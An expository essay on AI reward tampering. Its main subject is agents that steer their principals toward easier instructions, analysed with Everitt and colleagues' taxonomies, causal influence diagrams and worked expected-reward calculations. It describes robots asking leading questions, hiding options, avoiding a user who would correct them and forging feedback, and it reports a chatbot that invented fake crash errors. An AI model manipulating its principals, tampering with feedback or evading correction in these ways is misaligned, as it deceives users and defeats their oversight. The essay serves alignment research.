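# Inducing Easy Instructions as a Form of Feedback Tampering

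## Instructions, rewards and the incentive to be asked for less

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. For many agents, the objective is to do what a principal tells them, where the principal is the person or body whose instructions the agent should follow. An agent that earns credit for satisfying instructions can do well by getting good at the work, or by acting so that the principal's next instruction is easier to satisfy than it would otherwise have been. The second approach is inducing an easy instruction, or steering for short. Steering closely resembles reward tampering, which is an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward. Theorists distinguish tampering with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it and with its inputs. How steering fits among these types depends on definitions and on some diagrams.

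In the 2019 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine a robot that collects things for its user. Rocks are easy to find and diamonds are rare. The robot asks the user which to collect, but makes rocks the very likely answer by assuring the user that people who ask for rocks can expect a life of luxury after death. That claim is absurd, but a subtler robot could get the same answer by naming rocks first or by mentioning how long the last diamond took.

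### Why an easier instruction looks better

The robot illustrates a general claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. In *User manipulation*, he wrote that a "Task AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that takes user instructions "will forecast greater success in the eventualities where it receives easier user instructions", at least by default and unless its designers prevent this. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, defines a Task AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to finish with a bounded amount of effort. Part of its appeal is that it can query the user before and during a task, and the robot's leading question is one such query.

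Yudkowsky's sentence is short, but the incentive to steer rests on three premises:

1. Success at carrying out instructions is what the agent aims at, whatever those instructions turn out to be.
2. Instructions differ in difficulty, so the agent's expected success depends on which one comes.
3. The agent can affect which one comes.

The forecast follows from the premises about success and difficulty alone. A robot that couldn't speak to its user could still predict a better day if the user happened to say "rocks", just as a farmer can predict a better harvest if it rains. If the robot's behaviour can influence the instruction, the prediction also gives it a reason to try to get the user to say "rocks".

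Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, traces the problem to the way a designer writes down the objective. Suppose the AI chooses its policy *p* (its rule for acting) to maximize the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. Spelled out over the possible instructions *i*, that probability is

P(success | *p*) = Σ*ᵢ* P(*i* | *p*) × P(success | *i*, *p*)

The designer presumably had the last factor in mind, which is how well the policy does given instruction *i*. But the formula also includes P(*i* | *p*), the chance that the user gives instruction *i* if the AI behaves as *p* prescribes, and the maximization covers both factors. The instruction is therefore a variable that the policy can influence, though the designer may have pictured it as a constant. If the instruction were fixed at "diamonds", the AI could only try to increase P(success | diamonds, *p*), and persuading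 the user to ask for rocks would not increase it.

This argument rests only on the form of an objective. No experiment supports it, and it applies only to the extent that a real system behaves like a maximizer of that objective. Still, some people want to build a system close to such a maximizer. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* recommends an AGI that "wants" only to follow a human's instructions, partly because this avoids having to specify human values precisely.

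### Observed and intended reward

Whether steering counts as reward tampering depends on what the reward is. Everitt and colleagues use the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries to maximize a numerical score. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In each state the agent receives a reward, a number that a reward function computes from the state. A standard RL agent picks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the episode. In the paper's running example, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

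Textbook RL takes for granted that the designer has found a reward function for which piling up reward amounts to doing the job. Everitt and colleagues question that assumption, and so they keep two rewards apart. The observed reward is the number the agent actually receives, the output of whatever reward function is running at the time (the implemented reward function). The intended reward is what the agent would get in the same state from a function that rewarded exactly the task the user wants done. In symbols:

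- observed reward: R*ₜ* = R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₜ*)
- intended reward: R\**ₜ* = R(S*ₜ*; Θ\*)

Here S*ₜ* is the state at time *t*, and Θ is a parameter that determines what the reward function rewards. Θ*ₜ* is its value for the current function, and Θ\* is its value for the intended one. A standard RL agent maximizes the observed reward.

An instruction can set Θ*ₜ, since a system can learn its reward function from what its user tells it. Suppose the robot's user wanted diamonds all along. After the talk of the afterlife, the user asks for rocks, the implemented reward function now rewards rocks, and the robot brings them. Observed reward is high and intended reward is zero. Calling the intended reward zero assumes there is a fact about what the user wanted that the conversation didn't change, and for some instructions there may be no such fact.

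### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a set of nodes, one for each relevant quantity, connected by arrows. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) showed how to infer an agent's incentives from such a diagram. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to the problem of getting an AI to report its beliefs honestly in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

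Square nodes are decisions, diamond nodes are utilities, and round nodes are chance nodes, which cover everything else. The agent maximizes the expected sum of the utilities, which in RL are the rewards. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node into a decision is an information link, which means the agent knows that node's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

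The robot's problem fits into three steps. The robot asks its question; the user replies and the robot goes searching; the robot delivers.

| Node | Kind | What it stands for | Arrows into it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | chance | what the user wants | nothing |
| Question | decision | how the robot words its question | nothing |
| Instruction | chance | what the user asks for | preference, question |
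| Search | decision | what the robot looks for | instruction (information link) |
| Delivery | chance | what the robot brings back | search |
| Reward | utility | 1 if the delivery matches the instruction, otherwise 0 | delivery, instruction |

Much of the diagram's content is in its missing arrows. It has no information link from preference to search, because the robot cannot observe the user's preference. It also has no arrow from preference to reward, so what the user wants affects the reward only through what the user says. Friedl and colleagues leave out an arrow for a similar reason in their diagram of an AI weather reporter, which answers questions using measurements such as temperature and rainfall. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

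The drawing also leaves out probabilities. A full model specifies, for every node except the decisions, the probability of each value given the nodes that point to it. In a worked version of the rocks story, for example, a search for diamonds succeeds a quarter of the time and a search for rocks always succeeds. The agent's policy supplies the probabilities for the decision nodes, and the policy can depend only on what the information links make available.

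### Two rules for spotting instrumental goals

Everitt and colleagues call an event an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it increases the agent's observed reward. The word "goal" implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life, and perhaps not much about how it reasons. The paper leaves open whether a system needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit such an event, and a robot might learn to ask leading questions by trial and error.

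Together, the two conditions mean that influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path in the diagram (one that follows the arrows forward) from a decision to a reward. The part of the path from the decision to X represents the agent's ability to affect X, and the part from X to the reward represents the usefulness of doing so. The robot's instruction node meets this test because it lies on the path question → instruction → reward. The preference node fails it because no arrow leads from anything the robot decides to what the user likes, even though the robot would score better with a user who liked rocks.

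The 2019 definition of an incentive did not separate what an agent would gain from controlling from what it can control. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that the definition therefore counted events an agent cannot feasibly bring about. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass and would gladly control the weather, but no path leads from his decision to the weather. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proved that in diagrams with a single decision, there is no control incentive without a path, and wherever there is a path, some choice of numbers produces one. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method that restricts how far ahead an agent optimizes, applies this rule one action at a time and finds that an ordinary RL agent has a control incentive on every later state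 and reward in the episode. If the user is going to speak during the episode, the user's words are part of some later state.

Cutting the path anywhere removes the instrumental goal. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues show this with a question-answering system whose reward depends on whether its predictions come true. People read the answer and act on it, so there is a path answer → world → reward, and the system may earn reward by making self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of bankruptcy that scares off a company's investors. Stuart Armstrong's proposed counterfactual oracle breaks this path by flipping a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is zero whatever happens, which removes the arrow into the reward. On tails, the reward depends on the answer's accuracy but nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world.

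Under a further rule, if the agent can influence a variable X, and every path from X to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent can only want X to be more informative. X can help the agent only by improving those actions, which it does by carrying information about something else that affects the reward.

The 2019 paper's example is a system that recommends a calorie intake to optimize someone's fitness. The system cannot observe the person's physical activity, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. It would benefit from better tracker firmware, because a more accurate count allows a better recommendation. Inflating the count would only mislead the system itself. The system has no reason to influence the tracker's estimate of walking distance, which is derived from the step count and adds no information to it.

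In the robot's diagram, the instruction affects the reward through the robot's search, but it also has an arrow directly to the reward, so this rule gives no protection. If the direct arrow came from the preference node instead, the robot would score by bringing what the user wants, whatever the user said. The instruction would then matter only as evidence about the preference, and a leading question would spoil that evidence. Such a robot could still misbehave when seeking information. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences.

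### What a diagram cannot establish

Under both rules, a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one is present, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, and it may not under the actual probabilities. For example, Everitt and colleagues describe a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, so the agent would gain nothing by changing it. *MONA* words its theorem a little strongly. It states that the ordinary agent has a control incentive on all those later states, but the lemma behind the theorem shows only that the diagram admits one, meaning that some choice of numbers would produce it.

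The arrows therefore give only part of the robot's reason to steer the user. The arrow from question to instruction shows that the agent can affect what the user asks for, and the arrow from instruction to reward shows that its objective is to succeed at whatever instruction it gets. The diagram doesn't show the difference in difficulty between rocks and diamonds. If diamonds were as common as rocks, the arrows would be the same, but the robot would no longer gain anything by talking about the afterlife.

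A finding that an agent has no incentive to tamper is only as reliable as the diagram behind it. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to maximize the score directly. Few people diagramming the game beforehand would have drawn an arrow from the moves to the scoring program. Likewise, the robot's preference node is out of reach only because the table lists no arrow into it from the question. A persuasive enough robot might change what its user wants as well as what the user says.

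## Three kinds of reward tampering, later merged into two

The designer of a reinforcement learning task intends the agent to earn reward in a particular way. For example, a robot might be meant to earn reward by pushing a diamond into the goal area. In August 2019, Everitt and colleagues classified reward tampering by the other ways an agent could get reward. They described three kinds, in which the agent tampers with the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the information it receives. By the time their paper appeared in *Synthese* in November 2021, they had merged tampering with feedback into tampering with the reward function.

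### The 2019 version

In reward function tampering, the agent changes the implemented reward function itself, for example by editing its source code. The path in the diagram is:

action → reward function → reward

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, illustrate this with a grid that borrows a rule from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Words on the grid spell out what earns reward, and the agent can push them around. The user wants diamonds and the words initially reward diamonds, but the grid contains more rocks. A standard RL agent quickly learned to push the reward word and then collect rocks. It earned more reward than an agent designed not to tamper but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

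Feedback tampering arises because designers often can't write a good reward function from scratch. They train one instead, using a program called a reward model, which takes in feedback from the user and infers a reward function from it. The agent tampers with feedback when it improperly influences the data that goes into this program:

action → feedback → reward

In the paper's example, the robot can get feedback from an expert or a fool. The expert reports what rocks and diamonds are really worth to the user, while the fool gives both a value of +1. An agent that maximizes observed reward has a reason to seek out the fool, because every rock then adds to its reward. It does this only by choosing whom to ask, without lying or changing the reward model's code.

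In RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function), the agent leaves both the function and its training alone, and corrupts the information that the function receives about the world:

action → observation function → observation → reward

The observation function determines how the state of the world appears in the data. In the 2019 example, the robot and its reward function share a camera that shows the robot's own square and the eight squares around it. By stepping on a special tile, the robot can add a fake diamond to the camera's view. The fakes move with the robot, so if it covers the whole view with them and walks to the goal area, the reward function registers diamonds there. The fakes also block the robot's own view, so it would do better to scout and memorize the route first. If the reward function had its own camera, the robot could fake that camera's entire view and still see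 where it was going.

### Reward gaming

An agent can also earn undeserved reward without touching any of this machinery, by exploiting a flaw in the reward function as written. Everitt and colleagues call this reward gaming. They describe an elevator penalized for the total time people spend waiting. It picks people up as fast as it can but doesn't drop them off, because passengers on board no longer count as waiting. When the designers add travel time to the penalty, the elevator serves the lower floors well, but at busy times it skips the higher floors because the trip isn't worthwhile under the new penalty. It provides sensible service only when they penalize the square of the waiting and travel time. The reward function works exactly as programmed at every stage, on accurate information, and the earlier versions fail because the designers asked for the wrong thing.

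Everitt and colleagues present gaming and tampering as two separate types of "reward hacking" in their summary. Both versions of the paper also separate the two, but then describe RF-input tampering as a special case of gaming, on the grounds that a reward function that rewards a fake diamond has failed to infer the true state of the world. Taken strictly, those statements conflict. They are consistent if "gaming" refers to a flaw in the reward function and "tampering" refers to something the agent did, since a single episode can involve both. The 2021 version supports this reading with an example of gaming alone, in which the function assigns too much reward to certain states and the agent goes to them without changing how the world relates to what the reward function observes.

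The kinds of tampering also differ in whether a better reward function could prevent them. In principle, such a function could stop both the elevator and the robot with the taped camera. It couldn't stop an agent from replacing the reward function, because any penalty for doing so would disappear along with the function that imposed it. Feedback tampering falls in between. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, considered a learned reward function that penalizes the agent for feeding it corrupt data. They thought the penalty might work at first, but that an agent that systematically kept corrupting the data could eventually train the function to give it more reward than the penalty had taken away.

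### The 2021 definition

Everitt and colleagues now treat seizing control of the reward program and corrupting its feedback as one category, tampering with the reward function, because both change the implemented reward function in undesirable ways.

To cover both kinds, the paper defines the merged category in terms of the user's assumptions. The user assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that certain "intended-RF conditions" will hold, and hopes that under those conditions the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by causing some of these conditions to fail. In the formal model, the conditions are a subset of all possible state-action pairs.

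A new version of the rocks and diamonds grid shows how this works. Two numbers determine the reward at each step:

reward = Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

Each number is either +1 or −1, and each has a tile on the grid that flips it when the robot stands there. The initial settings mistakenly reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the robot visits the user, the user sets diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the robot earns 0 per step under either the original or the corrected settings, but 2 per step if both numbers are +1. An optimal standard RL agent sets both to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

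The intended-RF conditions here are that the robot doesn't avoid the user and doesn't visit the tiles that hold the two numbers. A robot that avoids the user leaves the reward function exactly as the designers wrote it, but it has still tampered, because the user was counting on a chance to correct the mistake. A robot that goes to the user and gets a new reward function breaks neither condition, even though it has greatly influenced that function.

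The quality of the definition depends on the list of conditions, and the paper's general description of that list is circular. The conditions are supposed to define tampering, but they typically include the agent not tampering with the source code or the feedback. The grid avoids this problem because its designers could state the conditions as places where the robot may or may not walk. For a robot that talks to people, someone would have to specify which remarks are off limits, which is much harder.

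The 2021 definition of RF-input tampering similarly depends on the designer's intentions. The agent tampers if it changes the relationship between the features that matter for the task and the reward function's input "beyond its intended range of variation". Designers expect a robot to change what its camera shows about the diamonds by turning its head, but not by putting a picture in front of the lens. The definition refers to features that matter for the task because the camera is still working in a literal sense when it shows the picture in front of it.

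Everitt and colleagues loosened one boundary but kept this one because the two kinds of tampering need different remedies. The implemented reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, so a designer can let the agent query it to see what reward any input would receive. But the camera image depends on the state of the world, and nobody can easily query what image a given state would produce.

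### Why a decision process alone doesn't reveal tampering

The standard model in RL, called a Markov decision process, has a reward function that never changes. Everitt and colleagues point out that this model doesn't contain enough information to determine whether an agent is tampering with its reward function.

The grid with the two adjustable numbers shows why. Anyone could redescribe it as a standard decision process by treating the numbers as part of the state, alongside the positions of the robot, rocks and diamonds. The reward is then a fixed function of the enlarged state:

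R̄(S*ₜ*, Θ*ₜ*) = R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₜ*)

Both descriptions give the same result and the same reward for every action, so the best policy is also the same. But in the enlarged description, the tile that flips a number is an ordinary part of the environment, like a switch that opens a door to a room with more reward, and stepping on it is a good move. To call it tampering, we have to add that these two numbers are the reward function and that the user expected the robot to leave them alone.

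One reader objected to Everitt that such models label the goal-changing actions too neatly, when they are really a messy subset of the actions that change the world. Everitt replied that the labels are a conceptual tool for separating the effects designers want the agent to use from those they don't, and that the agent itself doesn't need them. That is a fair defence of his remedy, which only requires the agent to be able to consult its present reward function. It doesn't help someone deciding whether a given act was tampering, who still needs the labels.

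### Earlier ways of dividing the problem

The 2019 paper replaced Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, which listed more problems and generated the list more mechanically. In that report, they drew a causal graph of the whole system and examined each node. For each function, they asked whether the designer could have got it wrong, whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent could modify it. For each signal, they asked whether it could be misleading and whether the agent could alter it. They applied these questions to three set-ups: a reward function written in advance, a human who hands out reward directly, and a reward function learned from human data.

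The concept of feedback tampering grew out of the set-up with learned rewards. In one scenario, an AI runs a city and learns what residents want from a web form. It discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes, and soon it is approving all its own actions. Everitt and Hutter call this data corruption. Their term covers interference with the data, with the human who supplies it, or with what that human sees, because the same remedies apply to all three.

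Another of Everitt and Hutter's examples resembles the robot that talks its user into asking for rocks. A robot finds paperclips easier to make than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a "suggestive question" that will very probably get the answer "paperclips". They classed this as misleading data, which they kept separate from data corruption. They blamed the program that learned from the answer, because a more intelligent one would have recognized that only one answer was plausible, whatever the supervisor preferred. Their reasoning is sound for the learning program, but it leaves out what the robot did. The robot's question influenced what a human said, which seems to fit their own broad use of "data corruption". The 2019 taxonomy has no category for misleading data, so a suggestive question must count either as feedback tampering or as not tampering at all.

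Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, built on the same report but left out the human. "Wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, and here it means an agent corrupting its own internals to get the maximum reward. The paper lists six things the agent can alter: its reward signal, its observations, its beliefs, and the three functions that produce them. The designer writes the reward function in advance and nobody updates it, so there is no feedback to corrupt.

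They tested four of the six, leaving out beliefs, in a simulated grid where stepping on a blue tile triggered the corruption. In the version with a corrupted reward signal, the tile set every later reward to about 10¹⁶. Agents with little computing power didn't always notice the opportunity, but agents that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. The experiments show that a planner will use such a tile when it can foresee the effect, but not how an agent would find an equivalent in a system whose designers hadn't put one there.

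Majha and colleagues count any action on these internal parts as wireheading, and concede that this might include a few desirable cases, such as an agent that repairs a human mistake. The intended-RF conditions avoid that result because they depend on what the user was relying on. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues discussed beliefs but did not make them a separate kind of tampering. They argued that their agents choose actions based on their current beliefs about the future, and so have nothing to gain from making their future selves believe something pleasant.

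Majha and colleagues also conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming (exploiting flaws in a reward function) are the only two types of misalignment. That looks too strong, because a trained model might itself be an optimizer whose objective differs from the reward used in training, a case the 2021 paper sets aside. Such a model could misbehave even if its reward function were perfect and nobody had tampered with it.

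Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of AI alignment, divided the field differently. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, he starts from a standard RL agent, which has an incentive to hack whatever supplies its reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. It has a clean solution, which is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current utility function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function. The hard problem arises when the function has to refer to what a human wants. The designer must define how much the human likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. Steering is an example of this problem, which Demski also describes as getting an agent to satisfy a human without giving it an incentive to make the human easy to satisfy.

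After the 2019 paper came out, Everitt matched the two schemes, equating Demski's easy problem with reward function tampering and his hard problem with feedback tampering. He couldn't place RF-input tampering. Demski later suggested that RF-input tampering has its own easy and hard parts. An agent that evaluates plans with an accurate model of the world will see through a faked camera image, but nobody can give it a perfect model.

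| What the agent interferes with | Everitt and Hutter, 2018 | Majha and colleagues | Demski, as matched by Everitt | 2019 taxonomy | 2021 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward or the program that computes it | reward corruption, reward function corruption | reward signal, reward function | easy problem | reward function tampering | reward function tampering |
| User data that trains the program | data corruption | no category | hard problem | feedback tampering | reward function tampering |
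| Information that the program receives | observation corruption | observation signal, observation function | no clear place | RF-input tampering | RF-input tampering |

### Gains and losses from the merger

Merging the categories removes the need to choose between them in some cases that were awkward to sort. In one example that recurs in this literature, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that makes its reward always maximal. Everitt and Hutter listed this as corruption of the reward function in 2018, but in 2021 it appeared as an illustration of feedback tampering. Either label is defensible, since the agent abuses the channel through which people correct it and also ends up with different code.

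The merger also lets one proof cover both editing code and corrupting feedback. If an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its implemented reward function by any route, it has no instrumental goal to influence it by either of these. Everitt and colleagues prove a result of this kind for one of their designs, under stated assumptions.

The 2021 model drops feedback tampering as a category. In its diagram, the next reward function depends on the current one, the intended one, the state and the agent's action. A single probability distribution covers both the agent's interference and the user's legitimate updates, and no node represents what the user said. The diagram therefore can't distinguish an agent that overwrites a file from one that talks its user into something. Everitt and colleagues still need feedback as a variable when they analyze agents that learn the intended reward function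 from user data, so they put nodes for the data back in and restate each of their assumptions to apply to data.

The merged category also combines Demski's easy problem with his hard one, and the two need different repairs. If an agent overwrites its reward program, the designers can restore a backup, and the user's past feedback is still sound. But if the agent has corrupted the feedback, retraining on the same records will reproduce the error. Asking the user again may not help either because, as Everitt and Hutter observed, the human is no longer really in the loop once the agent controls the data channel.

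The 2019 version is therefore more useful for analyzing steering. The robot that gets its user to ask for rocks doesn't alter the code or the camera. It directly changes only what the user says, a variable that the 2021 diagram of reward function tampering leaves out.

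## Why an induced instruction fits the feedback category

Everitt and colleagues list the forms of feedback that designers have used to train reward functions. A user can demonstrate a task, choose the better of two attempts at it, advise on which actions are worthwhile, write a reward function outright, or give verbal instructions. An instruction provides evidence about what to reward, as a demonstration does, even though it sounds more like an order. For example, the robot's program assigns no more reward to a diamond than to a rock until its principal says "diamonds".

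An instruction-following agent can have a very simple reward model, which takes the latest instruction and outputs a function that rewards carrying it out. The robot's diagram left out this step and had an arrow straight from the instruction to the reward. With the step included, the path is instruction → reward function → reward, and the instruction is in the same position as feedback in the 2019 taxonomy.

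The 2019 paper also includes the robot's "suggestive question", which promises a luxurious afterlife to people who ask for rocks, among its examples of feedback tampering. The robot steers its user, meaning that it influences them in order to get an instruction it can easily satisfy. A year earlier, Everitt and Hutter had blamed the learning program when a similar question produced the answer "paperclips", but the 2019 paper treats asking the question as a way the agent tampers with its own feedback.

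We reach the same answer by asking what change would get the robot rewarded for the right thing. Asking the principal again in neutral words would help, unless the talk of the afterlife has changed what they want. Reinstalling the reward program wouldn't help, because the program correctly turned "rocks" into a reward for rocks. Nor would a better camera, because the robot really did deliver rocks.

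An order to an obedient robot is arguably more than data. When the principal says "rocks", the robot's objective changes, so a robot that induces this order has changed its own reward function. This is correct under the 2021 definitions, but it doesn't affect the classification, since feedback tampering already counts as reward function tampering. Under the 2019 definitions, it matters how the robot changes the function. It can do so only through a person's answer, and that person might have said "diamonds" anyway.

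Steering is a mild form of feedback tampering. An agent that sends itself a wireless update can get the maximum reward for doing nothing, but the robot that asks a leading question still has to carry rocks, and its gain depends on how easy a job it can get the principal to ask for.

### The path through the principal

In the 2019 model, the feedback at each step depends on what the user wants and on the state of the world:

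D*ₜ* ~ P(· | Θ\*, S*ₜ*)

Here D*ₜ* is the feedback at time *t*, and Θ\* and S*ₜ* are the intended reward parameter and the state, as before. The reward model (RM) then computes the current reward parameter from all the feedback so far:

Θ*ₜ* = RM(D₁, …, D*ₜ*)

The robot's action doesn't appear in either formula. It affects the feedback only through the state, which includes everything about the world that bears on what the principal will say, such as what they have just heard and whether they are in the room. A leading question puts the world into a state in which the principal says "rocks":

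leading question (A₁) → principal has heard the pitch (S₂) → "rocks" (D₂) → reward (R₃)

The robot's next action affects the same reward by another path:

fetching a rock (A₂) → rock delivered (S₃) → reward (R₃)

Designers want the agent to earn its reward by the second path, by changing the world in ways the user cares about. The steering robot uses both paths. It still does a job for the user, but it first uses the feedback path to choose which job.

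The formula for feedback also measures how much the leading question damages the answer. Suppose the principal is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. An honest answer then carries one bit of information about which they want. If the principal would say "rocks" after the pitch regardless of what they wanted, the answer carries no information, yet the reward model treats it exactly like an honest one.

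### What a leading question is worth

In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues give a numerical example of feedback tampering. They reduce the grid to a single position and let the agent act twice. At the start, an expert truthfully reports whether the user wants rocks or diamonds. Each time it acts, the agent can look for a rock, look for a diamond, ask the expert again or ask a fool. A search for a rock always succeeds, and a search for a diamond succeeds with probability 0.25. The fool always says "rock". The agent earns 1 each time it gathers the item named in the most recent feedback, and 0 otherwise, so asking earns nothing.

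This becomes a case of steering if the principal gives both answers. They state their real preference when asked neutrally but say "rock" when asked a leading question. Suppose they want diamonds and have already said so, and the robot has two actions left.

| Plan | First action | Second action | Expected observed reward | Expected intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | look for a diamond (0.25) | look for a diamond (0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
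| Steer | ask a leading question (0) | fetch a rock (1) | 1 | 0 |

A standard RL agent steers the principal toward an easy instruction because that doubles the agent's expected observed reward. The principal can expect half a diamond from the obedient plan and none from the steering plan. Agents with other objectives can score the same two plans differently.

The recasting doesn't change the arithmetic, but it makes the problem harder to fix. Designers who know about the fool can tell the robot to ignore him, but they can't tell it to ignore its principal. The robot would instead have to discount an answer because of how it asked the question, regardless of who answered. The rule that the latest feedback counts also becomes more reasonable. People change their minds, and an obedient agent ought to act on its principal's newest instruction, whereas it is odd to let a fool overrule an expert.

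The recast version also needs two assumptions that the version with the fool didn't. One is that the leading question always works, although someone who has just asked for diamonds may well ask for them again. The other is that the question changes only what the principal says. If it made them really want rocks, the zero in the last column would be wrong, or at least not obviously right.

#### When steering pays

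The same comparison works for any number of actions. Let *n* be the number of actions left, *p* the chance that an attempt at the wanted task succeeds, and *q* the higher chance for the easy task. Each success earns 1. Obeying has an expected reward of *np*. Steering uses up one action and then earns *q* on each of the rest, for a total of (*n* − 1)*q*. It pays when

(*n* − 1)*q* > *np*, which rearranges to *n* > *q* / (*q* − *p*)

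For the robot, *q* / (*q* − *p*) is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, so steering is worthwhile whenever at least two actions are left. With one action left it is never worthwhile, because the robot would use that action to talk and couldn't fetch anything.

Dividing through by *nq* puts the condition in terms of relative difficulty: *p*/*q* < 1 − 1/*n*.

| Actions left | Steering pays if the wanted task's success rate is below this share of the easy task's |
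|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

On a long job, then, a small difference in difficulty is enough to make steering worthwhile. If the robot found diamonds 85% of the time and rocks 90% of the time, few people would think of rocks as the easy option, but the robot would still gain by steering if it had at least 19 actions left.

Persuasion doesn't have to be reliable either. Let the leading question work with probability *s*, and suppose that the robot goes back to looking for diamonds when it fails. The condition becomes

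*n* > 1 + *p* / (*s*(*q* − *p*))

With the original numbers and two actions left, the question pays if it works more than one time in three.

This analysis assumes that steering takes an extra action. If the robot has to ask the principal what to fetch anyway, a leading question takes no longer than a neutral one. Steering is then worthwhile whenever *q* is greater than *p* and the leading question has any chance of working. Yudkowsky's Task AGI would be in this position every time it asked a question.

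The condition also depends on every success earning more reward, as it does in the appendix, but many instructions ask for something only once. If the principal wants a single diamond, a robot with two actions has a 44% chance of finding one, while steering the principal to ask for a rock makes success certain. With twenty actions, the chance of finding a diamond is 99.7%, so steering could add only 0.3 percentage points. More time makes steering more attractive when the work repeats, but it can remove nearly all of the advantage for a single delivery. Neither calculation includes the possibility that the principal notices the trick and repeats the original request, which would make steering less attractive in both cases.

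### Sorting the variants

Asking a leading question is only one way an agent can end up with less to do. The table classifies seven things the robot might do under the 2019 taxonomy, on the assumption that each influence on the principal is improper. Whether each one is improper is a separate question.

| What the robot does | What it changes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a leading question | what the principal says | feedback tampering |
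| Hides the option of diamonds | what the principal knows, and so what they say | feedback tampering |
| Avoids a principal who is about to switch from rocks to diamonds | whether the principal gets to speak | feedback tampering |
| Writes itself a message saying "bring rocks" | what the system accepts as the principal's words | between feedback and reward function tampering |
| Changes "diamonds" to "rocks" in its task file | the record of the instruction | between feedback and reward function tampering |
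| Reports a delivery that never happened | the information about what it delivered | RF-input or feedback tampering, depending on who or what uses the report |
| Brings rocks when told to bring "stones" | nothing in the reward process | gaming |

Under the 2021 taxonomy, the first five rows are all reward function tampering, so the two awkward cases among them stop being awkward.

#### Hiding the harder option

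A robot that falsely tells its principal the diamonds have run out is engaging in feedback tampering rather than RF-input tampering, even though it corrupts information. The principal is misinformed, but the reward function still receives accurate information about what the robot delivers. It rewards rocks because the principal asked for them, believing there was no alternative.

A bank's chatbot came close to doing this in a test described in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026). The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and was allowed to give out billing data only after checking a one-time password. It was also instructed to stay in character, keep its rules secret and always try to help. When a user demanded the data and threatened to disconnect it, the chatbot gave three replies with invented error messages, as if the software had crashed. When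 the user then offered to go through the password check, it immediately resumed normal service.

In effect, the fake crash replaced a request that the agent couldn't satisfy with one that it could. It is an imperfect example of steering, because the agent was right to refuse the first request, and nothing indicates that it foresaw the second. In controlled follow-up tests, Rodríguez and colleagues made the user's main request impossible and then ruled out honest ways of declining it, one by one. The agent invented no obstacles in 360 turns when it could decline honestly, but under the stricter rules it invented them in six of eight long conversations. In a separate run, it blamed a slow hand-off between the customer record system and a billing module, although its prompt mentioned neither the module nor a hand-off. The prompts for these tests also permitted plausible explanations and hinted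 at the strategy. The tests are better evidence of how a model behaves without an honest option than of how it behaves with one.

#### Avoiding the principal

If the robot's current instruction is "rocks" and it expects the principal to switch to diamonds at their next meeting, it can keep the easy job by not turning up. An agent in the 2019 grid can likewise avoid both the expert and the fool. Avoidance affects the feedback by leaving it empty, so the earlier instruction stays in force.

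Staying away also takes fewer actions than persuasion, because the robot uses none on talking. It earns *nq* by staying away and at most *np* after the switch, so it gains from avoidance whenever the current job is easier than the next one, even with a single action left. Avoidance doesn't strictly meet the definition of steering, because the principal gives no next instruction for the robot to make easier.

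A lack of feedback is weak evidence of tampering on its own, though. In the appendix's model, the agent gets no feedback on any step it spends gathering, so a robot that works hard at finding diamonds gets as little feedback as one that hides from its principal. To tell them apart, someone has to know that the designers were relying on the meeting.

#### Instructions that the principal never gave

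An agent can also leave the principal out and forge data that should come from a person. The 2019 list of feedback tampering includes two examples of this: the AI that runs a city and submits preferences to itself, and a robot that triggers its own reward button.

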